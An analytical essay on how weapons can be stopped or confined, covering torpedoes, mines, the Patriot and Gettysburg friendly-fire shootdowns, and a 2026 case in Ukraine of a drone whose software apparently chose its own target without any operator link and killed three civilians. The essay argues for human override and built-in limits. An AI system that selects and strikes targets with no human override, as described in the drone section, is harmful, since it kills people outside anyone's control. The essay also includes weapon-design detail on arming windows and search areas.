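In early 1961 a torpedo started running inside the American submarine *Abraham Lincoln*. The submarine's weapons officer recalled the incident decades later in an article for the Naval Submarine League. During routine maintenance, somebody plugged a test cable upside down into a Mark 37 torpedo. When the crew turned on the test set, the current activated the battery and started the motor while the torpedo lay in its rack. The motor broke the locks on the propellers and kept gaining speed. The battery was heating up a few inches from the warhead.

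The crew tried to stop the torpedo's motor with its anti-circular-run switch. They changed the submarine's course, expecting the switch to register the movement as a turn by the torpedo and cut the power. This failed because the switch measured turns against the gyroscope, which was still caged (locked in position). They finally turned the gyroscope with a hand crank on the test set, which tripped the switch and stopped the motor. Then they removed the exploder and fired the torpedo into the Norwegian Sea.

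This points to a common-cause failure that could also occur after a normal launch. If the gyroscope stays locked when the torpedo leaves the tube, the torpedo has no heading to steer by and may circle, and the switch that should detect the circle has nothing to measure. The limit therefore works against a jammed rudder but not against a dead gyroscope. A second sensor can cover that case, for example a timer that stops the motor if the rudder stays hard over for longer than any planned turn requires. Engineers should test the arrangement by running a torpedo with its gyroscope deliberately locked as well as one with a jammed rudder.

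By the officer's account, the Navy alerted its submarines immediately and soon issued a modification to prevent a repeat.

### Depth and distance

A homing torpedo turns towards whatever it detects, so a turning limit gives less protection once the search has begun. The first one the US Navy developed was the Mark 24, which aircraft dropped against submarines from 1943. It had four underwater microphones around its body. Its guidance steered towards the side with the stronger sound and could not distinguish a German propeller from an Allied one.

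The designers of the Mark 24 and Mark 27 homing torpedoes used depth limits to keep them from attacking friendly vessels. According to the Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a history of these torpedoes, a switch turned off the Mark 24's homing if it rose above a depth of about 40 feet, and the torpedo went back to a fixed depth. This protected surface ships, but it also prevented the weapon from attacking a submarine on the surface. The Mark 27, which submarines fired at the warships hunting them, had a switch that kept it from homing on anything below a set depth. This protected the submarine that had launched it, provided that the submarine was below that depth.

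The depth limit did not have to be accurate to the foot, because friendly vessels and targets were usually at very different depths. For cases when they were at similar depths, the Allies relied on a rule that their aircraft not drop homing torpedoes when operating with surface ships against submarines. Even so, one of these torpedoes chased the British escort carrier *Biter*.

A depth switch on the guidance also does not keep the torpedo itself below a set depth. NavWeaps recounts trials of the later Mark 41 in which crews dropped torpedoes over the side of a 38-foot recovery boat. With one sensor set a certain way, the torpedo could leap out of the water, and one flew over the boat. To keep a torpedo below a ceiling, a designer has to test the rudders and depth control as well as the homing switch.

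At the start of the run, the usual protection for the ship that fired the torpedo is distance. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a US Navy textbook, explains that a homing torpedo follows its gyroscope with the homing turned off until it has covered a preset distance. As *Tang* showed, this protects the ship only if the torpedo runs straight. The battery also limits how long the torpedo can run, and no software fault can extend that limit. The Navy's original requirement for the Mark 24 was 12 knots for five to 15 minutes, a range of one to three nautical miles.

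Modern torpedoes combine several of these limits. The War Zone's *Modern Submarine Torpedo Attacks Are Nothing Like What You See* lists the settings the crew must enter before launch: course, depth, the range at which the search begins, and the boundaries of a "kill box". A wire to the submarine lets the operator redirect the torpedo or shut it down. If the wire breaks, the torpedo follows its last command, and the kill box becomes the main limit keeping it away from other ships.

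Even a box that works perfectly cannot keep a torpedo from hitting the wrong vessel inside it. During a trial of the Mark 35, the crew of the destroyer *Sarsfield* classified a sonar contact as the target submarine *Manta* and fired a practice torpedo. Both crews heard a solid hit on sonar, but the torpedo had not hit *Manta*. Unofficially, people wondered whether another submarine had been spying on the exercise. Nobody established what the torpedo had struck, and the review board declared the run invalid.

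### Weapons that wait

A land mine stays where it is, so the danger comes from how long it stays live after the soldiers who laid it have left. The designer has to limit that time, since limits on distance, depth or turning do not help. One method is self-destruction, in which the mine explodes after a set period. Another is self-deactivation, which leaves the mine in the ground but unable to fire, for example because its firing circuit needs a battery that runs down.

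The two mechanisms work best together. Suppose that an army lays 1,000 mines, that one self-destruct mechanism in ten fails, and that one battery in 100 outlasts its planned life:

live mines left = 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1

The self-destruct mechanisms alone would have left 100 live mines. The improvement depends on the two mechanisms failing independently, as it does with duplicate termination systems on a missile. If a manufacturing fault disables both mechanisms in one mine in 100, that fault leaves ten live mines, and independent failures of both mechanisms leave roughly one more. An army that specifies only the final figure can't tell whether the mines it has bought share such a fault. It needs separate tests of the timer and the battery, including tests in cold ground, where a battery may drain more slowly.

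Self-deactivation also leaves 99 unexploded mines that a farmer cannot distinguish from the live one, so people will have to treat the whole field as dangerous until someone clears it. Self-destruction removes that problem for the mines that explode, but each may kill anyone nearby when its timer runs out.

A time limit on a drifting mine is also a distance limit. In a current of two knots, the mine can travel two nautical miles in an hour and 336 in a week. A limit of a few hours, unlike one of several weeks, can therefore keep it within a stretch of water that the minelayer can warn shipping about.

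### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

A loitering munition or an attack drone can search a much larger area than a torpedo, and it may do so over a city. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian fixed-wing drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* published an investigation on 24 August, based on accounts from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage.

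According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which summarises the investigation, operators sent about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line without designating an exact target. On arrival, the software in one drone picked something to hit, most likely the propane tanks that its makers had trained it to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building, struck the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there.

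The drones had cameras but no antenna that could receive an operator's commands. If the investigators are right, this drone had no human override because its builders left it out, not because of a fault or enemy jamming. Once it was in the air, nobody could have stopped it by command.

#### How strong the evidence is

The account makes two claims that need different proof. The first is that the drone had no link to an operator. The missing antennas and the radio silence of the whole group support this, though a silent drone could still have received commands. The second is that software selected the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna cannot prove this, because the drone might have been flying a programmed route. The stronger evidence came from a small onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, whose contents were not encrypted.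 Ukrainian specialists said they had found terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects the drone was meant to attack.

Reporters saw and photographed these computers in two other drones, which had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the part in the photographs was its own. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. All claims about that drone therefore come from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. By the grades used for the other cases, the mechanism is attested but not documented.

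Published accounts also differ on how firmly they call it a first, and the more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Hindustan Times quotes Kateryna Bondar, of the think tank CSIS, as calling it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she makes this conditional on the findings being confirmed. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, says experts believe it was the first such case.

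A drone with no receiver cannot be recalled, whether it selects its own targets or flies a fixed route, so the uncertainty about target selection matters less to the design of a stop than it might seem. Target-selection software does affect where the drone may strike, and so how tightly its built-in limits need to confine it.

### Why armies leave out the link

Both armies jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before reaching a target. A drone that needs no radio link keeps flying, and it sends no signals that might help an enemy find its operator. The parts are also cheap, and the Nvidia computer starts at $249, according to Hindustan Times.

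Most drones with such software still leave the choice of target to a person. In International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Viktoria Kovalchuk of the Ukrainian defence-technology agency Brave1 explains that the operator locks on to a target and the software steers the rest of the way, so jamming in the last part of the flight has no effect. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law claims that its module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone. If that is true, each hit costs at least 40 per cent less, since an army pays at most 1.2 times as much for at least twice as many hits. Those are a seller's figures, but even half the claimed improvement would tempt an army that loses thousands of drones a month.

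The two designs differ greatly in how long the drone flies without an override. In recent Ukrainian tests, each drone had to lock on to a vehicle from at least 500 metres away. At 100 km/h, it would cover 500 metres in 18 seconds. At the same speed, a drone with no link from launch needs more than eight minutes to fly the 14 kilometres from the front line to the petrol station. In that time, a family may arrive there, or the operators may discover that they loaded the wrong target. With the first design, a person has also seen the target shortly before the attack.

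An army can keep the override on some drones despite jamming. Russia and Ukraine also use drones that trail an optical fibre, which no jammer can block. The fibre carries the picture back and can carry a stop command to the drone. It also limits the drone's range and may snag or break, so it won't suit every attack.

A drone that needs no link to complete its mission can still carry a small receiver that accepts only an abort command. Operators can then stop the attack unless the enemy jams the receiver, in which case the mission continues as it would have without one. The receiver transmits nothing, so it doesn't reveal the drone's position. Jamming therefore doesn't justify leaving out the receiver, though it explains why an army would want a drone that can work without a link. A better objection is that the enemy might forge the abort command, so the command needs coding that is hard to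 forge.

### Replacing the missing link

When a drone has no receiver, or jamming has made its receiver useless, operators have to rely on built-in limits to reduce the danger. The following limits all act on the warhead, because a drone that only changes course can still explode.

| Limit | How the drone measures it | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Position, from satellites or from matching camera images to stored terrain | People and wrong targets inside the area; errors in position |
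| Time | A separate clock | Anything that goes wrong before time runs out |
| Direction of attack | Compass or gyroscope | Whatever lies beyond the target on the permitted line |
| Final approach | Camera or range sensor | Mistakes in recognising the target |

#### Area

Shrinking the search area is the most effective of these measures because the number of possible mistakes falls with the square of the radius. Suppose a city has 50 objects per square kilometre that resemble the target, and the software wrongly accepts one in 100 of them. A drone that searches everything within one kilometre of its aim point covers 3.14 square kilometres and will mistake one or two objects for the target on an average flight. If the radius is 100 metres, it will make such a mistake on about one flight in 60.

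The permitted radius is of little use if it is smaller than the drone's position error. If satellite navigation is jammed and the drone drifts by 1 per cent of the distance flown, it may be 140 metres off after 14 kilometres, too far for a 100-metre radius to mean much. Matching the ground below to stored images can correct the drift, but the drone must be able to detect when the match has failed, as it may in fog, after snowfall or over a district changed by shelling. The safest rule is to subtract the possible error from the permitted radius and keep the warhead disarmed if nothing is left. With a permitted radius of 500 metres and a possible error of 140, the warhead may arm only within 360 metres of the aim point.

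#### Time

An area limit depends on the same navigation system that steers the drone, so one fault can send the drone to the wrong place while the system shows it in the right one. A time limit avoids this problem because it relies on a clock. The crew can calculate the expected flight time and allow the warhead to arm only around the time of arrival.

Wind makes this limit imprecise. At 100 km/h in still air, the 14 kilometres take 8.4 minutes. A 20 km/h tailwind shortens the flight to seven minutes, and an equal headwind lengthens it to ten and a half. If the crew cannot rule out either, the arming window has to last three and a half minutes, in which the drone covers nearly six kilometres. Such a window costs almost nothing and will prevent a lost drone from exploding in another town half an hour later, but it will not protect the house next to the target.

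#### The final approach

None of these limits would obviously have saved the people at Zaporizhzhia. The drone was roughly where and when it was meant to be, and it hit a building beside the petrol station. A rule that armed the warhead only in the last 50 metres before a recognised target might have helped. If the wall was farther than that from the tanks, the drone would have hit it without a full explosion. Fuel, batteries and the impact can still kill somebody, but far fewer people are at risk.

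The drone would then have left a live charge in a residential street. Clearance teams have to expect this anyway, since Meduza reports that several of the Russian drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. A disarmed drone should therefore have a visible mechanical barrier between the detonator and the main charge, so that a bomb-disposal team can see and trust that it is disarmed. Exploding in the air would leave less to clear up, but over a city the fragments could kill people below.

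Built-in limits only confine an attack to what its planners intended. According to local services cited by Rzeczpospolita, the drones tested around Zaporizhzhia were aimed at petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military targets. If the operators choose a petrol station among apartment blocks, a drone that hits it may kill more people than one that misses.

#### Setting the limits

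Many of these limits must be set for each mission, and crews in a hurry may enter a wrong value or skip the step. The Mark 35 torpedo originally had two safety switches that its crew had to set to ready before launch. Destroyer crews kept overlooking the second, which guarded against starting the battery by accident, and the torpedoes did not run. The Navy removed that switch. The effect of a forgotten setting depends on the default. A forgotten switch left the Mark 35 inert, but if a drone's search area is unlimited until someone enters a boundary, forgetting to enter one would release the drone with no limit on where it searches. A drone should therefore be unable to arm if any of its boundaries is missing.

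A Swedish trial in January 2026 combined built-in limits with a human override. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a BAE Systems drone that found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the boundaries and started the mission. The drone stayed connected throughout, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. The trial showed that the software could complete an attack without help, but it was a weaker test of the boundaries because the drone found a suitable target inside them. To learn whether the boundaries hold, the testers would have to place the most attractive target just outside them, disconnect the link, feed the drone a false position and see whether the warhead stays safe.

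## Giving operators the time and the knowledge to intervene

Built-in limits matter most when nobody can reach the weapon. The crew of an air-defence battery or a warship, however, sits at a console with a stop that usually works. That stop is still useless if the crew has only seconds to use it, or if the screen shows no reason to.

The problem is sharpest in supervised automatic mode, in which the weapon fires by itself unless a watching operator prevents it. To prevent a wrong shot, the operator has to fit three steps into the time available:

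time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time until the weapon fires

A better button shortens only the third step, which is usually the shortest already. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, writes that operators are always present to take over naval guns such as the Phalanx if needed. They may still have too little time to intervene. If a gun fires 50 rounds a second and its operator takes two seconds to notice that it is firing at the wrong target, it will have fired 100 rounds before the operator reaches for the switch.

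### How the Patriot came to fire by itself

The American Patriot system uses a radar, a control station and missile launchers to protect troops and bases from aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode it fires under an operator's supervision, while in semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the shot. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the logic of its automatic mode to Safeguard, which the Army built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the Army could accept a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks, and early studies found that its software handled unusual situations badly.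 The Army introduced the system in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Such engagements are too fast and complex for a person to control each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses on friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the system after the war and kept using the mode. He objects mainly that once a crew had selected it, they had few points at which to influence what the computer did next.

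### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

A Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The jet was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent, at nearly 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which had the wreckage, the accident data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, so the mechanism is well documented by the standards of this field.

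The Patriot's computer checked the Tornado's flight path against its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The programmers had based those criteria on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a jet descending towards the base met them. The crew's screen then showed a symbol for a missile coming straight at their battery.

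The computer's other check was identification friend or foe, or IFF, in which a radio on the ground sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply, and the board concluded that its IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could use Mode 4, which is encrypted, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board believed that the missing codes made the accident more likely. However, loading them would have helped only if the fault was confined to Mode 4, and a power failure could have disabled both modes.

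The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. With a wider picture of the air traffic, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

#### A minute to decide

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The board's figure deserves more weight because the board investigated this one event and had the aircraft's recorder, and Hawley may have been counting from a later point in the engagement. Either would have been long enough to hold fire, but the crew had no reason to, because the symbol, the course and the lack of an IFF response were consistent with one another.

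The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. How long a crew can afford to wait for a real missile follows from the distances and speeds:

latest launch = time for the threat to reach the last safe distance − time for the interceptor to get there

Suppose a threat is 40 kilometres away and closing at 700 metres a second, the battery must hit it at least five kilometres out, and the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second. The threat needs 50 seconds to reach that distance and the interceptor needs five, so the crew can wait 45 seconds before launching. If they want time for a second shot in case the first misses, and need five seconds to see the result, they must launch the first within 28 seconds. Allowing for a second shot is the military case for firing early, but it doesn't justify firing at once.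 A console that counted down to the latest launch time would let the crew use the remaining seconds to look for signs of a mistake.

The American investigation was less critical than the RAF board's. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing rules. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot or its crew. The board also faulted the planning of air routes and the misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF, and this willingness to criticise its own side makes its criticism of the Patriot more credible.

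### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They ordered batteries to leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This arrangement was in force eleven days later, when a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

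According to Hawley, the radar picture showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the director either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a new type that carries its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. It found no ballistic missile and steered to the F/A-18.

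Central Command gave a different account, summarised in a press report in the AI Incident Database. In that account, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, when a battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile, and the battalion's coordination centre made the same mistake. Hawley had also written in 2007 that the system misclassified the aircraft, and described a false track only in his later account. If the computer misclassified a real aircraft, better identification might have saved it, but if the track was false from the start and had nothing to do with the aircraft, only a check on whether the missile existed would have prevented the launch. There is no full published investigation to settle which account is right.

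The order to make the launchers ready offers a clearer lesson. Standby served as a stop, but in automatic mode, taking a launcher out of standby was the same as firing it. A designer can separate the two by having the system switch to semi-automatic mode whenever a launcher leaves standby, so that each shot still needs its own approval. The console should also warn whoever gives the order that a launcher will fire at a particular track as soon as it is ready.

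An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, on the grounds that there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight. The director had to realise that the order had started an attack, then find the error, then send the abort. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 20 seconds. That may be enough time for someone looking for a mistake, but the director believed that a ballistic missile was on its way.

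The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorisation first, so Hawley says the decision took the Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

### Why the crews believed the screen

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, Michael Vane, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people cannot reliably do this. Someone who watches a system perform correctly for weeks stops checking it, and needs longer to understand what is happening when it goes wrong.

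The Army's air-defence culture had made this worse by teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills that tactical officers needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training as "rote drills" and called the Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of" crews with so little preparation. Tests before the war had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operator training did not cover this.

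Hawley has a stake in this account because he warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reached much the same conclusion. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic, that operators had learned to trust the software, and that the displays and software suited a heavy missile attack better than the war the crews were fighting.

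#### One missile among thousands of friends

The board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. When friends outnumber enemies by more than 4,000 to one, even a very accurate classifier raises many of its alarms over friends:

share of alarms that are real = real missiles ÷ (real missiles + friendly flights × false-alarm rate)

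| False alarms per friendly flight | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Share of alarms that are real, with nine missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Less than 1 | 96% |

The Patriot's actual record falls between the last two rows. American batteries fired wrongly twice in 41,000 flights, or once in every 20,500, yet those two shots made up 18 per cent of their 11 engagements. The system is highly reliable by the first measure, but an operator facing a missile symbol needs the second. The true rate of false alarms may have been higher still, because the count includes only false alarms that ended in a shot.

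A missing IFF reply is weak evidence for the same reason. If one in 100 friendly flights had a fault that kept it from replying, about 410 of the 41,000 would have looked like possible enemies. The Defense Science Board judged that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and wondered why nobody had fixed it.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that there was no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane, because the Iraqi air force was grounded. Never firing at aeroplanes is a sound rule, but it would not have saved either aircraft, since both crews believed they were firing at missiles. Crews should also treat any missile track that could be an aircraft as an aircraft until they can rule that out.

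#### What the Army changed, and what recurred

The Army added oversight to the decision to fire and began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training. It taught operators to question the computer's classification. It also tested a larger command centre, because two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone.

Hawley's team watched the unit prepare for and run an operational test of these changes after new software arrived in 2005 and 2006. He does not treat the result as a success, because shootdowns of friendly aircraft, simulated or real, and the faults that lead to them were still far too frequent. The unit had trained poorly, so the test could not separate the effect of the new equipment from that of weak crews. It does suggest that new software and an extra layer of command are not enough by themselves. In 2017, Hawley wrote that the same kinds of incident still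 occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert.

### The *Gettysburg*, 22 December 2024

Requiring a person to approve every shot would not have prevented a more recent case. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against drones and missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi rebels. Shortly before 2 am, it fired a missile at a Navy F/A-18 that was coming in to land on the carrier. The two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18, whose pilot had a hand on the ejection handle.

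The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile, and the captain decided to fire. The investigators found that this decision was wrong given the information available. They also found that the captain had lost situational awareness and that the team in the combat information centre could not help him regain it.

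Several sources of information had failed together. The ship's IFF had broken down repeatedly during the deployment, and the people on watch did not know it was not working that night. The data link that shares aircraft positions was degraded, the radar on the airborne early-warning aircraft had problems, and the ship had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The *Gettysburg* had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan the air strikes of 21 December, the day before.

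The crew of the second jet saw the first explode before the second missile left the ship. A cease-fire in that interval would have prevented the second shot. People called for one, but according to the investigation others ignored the calls or did not hear them. The *Gettysburg* therefore had both failures, because nobody at the console had reason to doubt the target and the people who did have doubts could not stop the firing.

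The Navy says the IFF problem affected other ships too. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system and has started 15 training initiatives. It did not disclose what action it took against individuals.

### Has human control become nominal?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that such cases belong to a pattern. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems from around the world and examined failures of four in detail: the Patriot, the American Aegis, and the Russian-designed Buk and Tor. They claim that human control over particular shots has become "meaningless", both because the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate and because decades of handing tasks over to machines have left operators little to control. They add that armies have come to accept this reduced role as normal without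 openly deciding on it.

The failures differ in how much time people had and what they did with it.

| Aircraft shot down | Who decided to fire | Time to judge | What the crew did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Captain of the cruiser *Vincennes* | About four minutes | The airliner was climbing, not descending |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew | About a minute | The aircraft's IFF had failed |
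| F/A-18, 2003 | The Patriot, after an order to make launchers ready | Not published | The order would cause a launch |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Crew of a lone Buk launcher, mode unknown | Not known | Probably, that the target was civilian |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Tor crew, probably in manual mode | About ten seconds, by Iran's account | The target was an airliner, not a cruise missile |
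| F/A-18, 2024 | Captain of the *Gettysburg* | Not published | The ship's IFF was not working |

Only one shot in the table clearly came from a machine in automatic mode. In most of the others, a person decided to fire using poor information, so the evidence supports the claim about knowledge better than the claim about automation. The *Vincennes* is the clearest example. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The crew told the captain that the airliner was descending, as an attacking jet might, although the display showed it climbing. The frigate *Sides*, which did not have Aegis, was receiving the same radar data, and its captain held fire because he judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

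Four failures also cannot show how often operators stop a wrong shot. Bode and Watts had a policy aim as well. They support a treaty requiring meaningful human control and published their study with the campaign group Drone Wars UK.

Their three conditions for real control still give designers a practical test. Operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know what is happening around them, and have the time and ability to question the machine's output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of the three, although it had an ordinary working control over the launch.

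### The cost of holding fire

People can also die when operators are slower and more cautious. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. According to Bode and Watts, the crew had watched the jet for an hour and the captain had decided not to engage. The Navy then gave its captains more freedom to shoot, and in July 1988 the *Vincennes* destroyed an airliner with 290 people on board. Changing the rules replaced the error of not firing on an attacker with the error of firing on civilians. More information might have prevented both.

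Approving each shot also takes too long against a salvo. If ten missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs 12 seconds to check each one, it can check only five in that time. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts a high level of automation against such an attack, and warns that operators who distrust the machine too much can also cause losses.

The Patriot's record in 2003 supports him. The Defense Science Board reports that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, and that none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Such claims need checking, because Bode and Watts recall that officials credited the Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991, while a report for Congress put the overall share below 9 per cent. The 2003 figures are more credible because other sensors observed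 eight of the engagements, though the board was judging its own country's weapon.

Those nine missiles, however, came over about 30 days. The crews were using a mode built for a mass attack when attacks came one at a time, so they gave up their chance to think for speed they did not need. Automation can also give crews more time to think. If ten missiles arrive in one minute and the computer handles the eight on unmistakable ballistic paths, the crew has 30 seconds for each of the remaining two instead of six seconds for each of the ten.

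### Designing the decision to stop

#### Automatic fire off by default

A weapon should start in the mode that requires human approval to fire, and return to it after a restart, a change of crew or a loss of contact with headquarters. A commander should have to select automatic fire deliberately and specify the type of target, the sector of sky and the period it covers. If the permission expires after 15 minutes, someone has to decide again whether the attack is still under way. Without an expiry, a crew may forget to turn the mode off.

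A missile may arrive while the weapon is waiting for approval. A battery crew that expects a missile attack can keep automatic fire on for ballistic missiles only, since these usually fly higher and faster than any aircraft, and require approval for everything else. That limit would have protected the Tornado, which the computer classified as an anti-radiation missile, but not the F/A-18 if the false track looked like a ballistic missile. In that case, the weapon needs confirmation from a second radar, preferably far enough away that the same interference does not reach both.

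#### Displays that show doubt

MIT Technology Review describes how the Patriot's control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons. A missile icon looks the same whether the track fits the criteria perfectly or barely. The display should also show the evidence: speed, height, course, how many radars detect the object, and what else it could be. A label such as "Missile, or aircraft descending to Ali Al Salem" would have shown the Patriot crew what to check before firing at the Tornado.

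A missing IFF reply needs the most care in the display's design, because it can mean that the aircraft did not answer, that nobody asked in the right code, or that the equipment is broken. For the Tornado, an accurate display would have read "Mode 4: no reply. Mode 1: not asked, codes missing." On the *Gettysburg*, it would have shown that the ship's own IFF was down. Operators could easily detect such a fault if the display showed how long ago the system last received a valid reply from any aircraft. If dozens of friendly jets are flying and none has answered for ten minutes, the fault is almost certainly in the ship's equipment.

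Aircraft can provide part of the remedy. The RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a ground authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure. A crew that knows its IFF has failed can follow the procedures for returning without it. Safe return corridors, which the Defense Science Board also recommended, protect an aircraft even when nobody knows its IFF has failed.

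Too much information would slow the crew down again, so the display should draw attention to disagreement between sources. If every source supports the classification, one line saying so is enough. If a source contradicts it or is missing, the display should show this next to the fire button.

#### Practice with false tracks

A crew that fires at every track gets a perfect score in an exercise where every track is a real attack, but only 60 per cent if four in ten are friendly aircraft or radar errors. The Defense Science Board asked for training with "unbriefed surprises", and these should include broken IFF, false tracks and orders that trigger an unintended launch. The same sessions should also include hostile missiles, or crews will replace the habit of firing automatically with a habit of holding fire.

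Simulator results can also be assessed with the arithmetic used for flight termination systems. A crew that correctly holds fire on 59 false tracks in a row has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that it would wrongly fire on no more than one in 20. At ten false tracks a day, the test would take six days. A crew that fails is plainly not ready to supervise an automatic weapon. Passing is still a weak standard for real operations, because they involve thousands of friendly flights and people behave differently under real attack.

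#### A person who may stop fire

On the *Gettysburg*, people called for a cease-fire, but the calls had no effect. On the *Chancellorsville*, an officer who could have approved a shot at the approaching drone heard the alert and did not act. Air-defence teams therefore need one named person on each watch who has a switch that blocks new launches and the authority to use it without asking permission. Anyone may call for a stop, but everyone should know who has to carry it out. The person with the switch should not also decide when to fire, because someone who has just chosen a target will find it hard to question that choice.

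The switch should normally block fire at one track, with a separate setting to block the whole weapon, so that a crew unsure about one aircraft can hold fire on it without leaving the ship undefended. The commander should decide when to resume fire. The crew should hear a distinct tone and see the blocked track change on every console, since they can miss a spoken call among the others.

After a launch, the same person should look only for reasons to abort, while the rest of the team watches for the next threat. If a missile takes 20 seconds to reach its target, that adds 20 seconds to the time for judgement. The console can show how much time remains to abort. A crew firing a gun, or a missile that nobody can abort, has no such extra time and must do all its checking before the shot.

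## Protecting the stop from enemies and from false triggering

Any stop that can end a dangerous action can also end a useful one. An officer who can block a missile launch with one switch can leave the ship undefended by pressing it at the wrong moment. A flight termination charge can destroy a missile that is on course, and a drone that lands when its link fails will also land when an enemy jams the link. Accidental interference or pressing a switch by mistake can cause the same damage.

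Codes, confirmations and delays make a false stop less likely, but each adds a way for a genuine stop to fail. To balance the two error rates, a designer first has to judge how much harm each kind of error would do.

### Stopping on command or on silence

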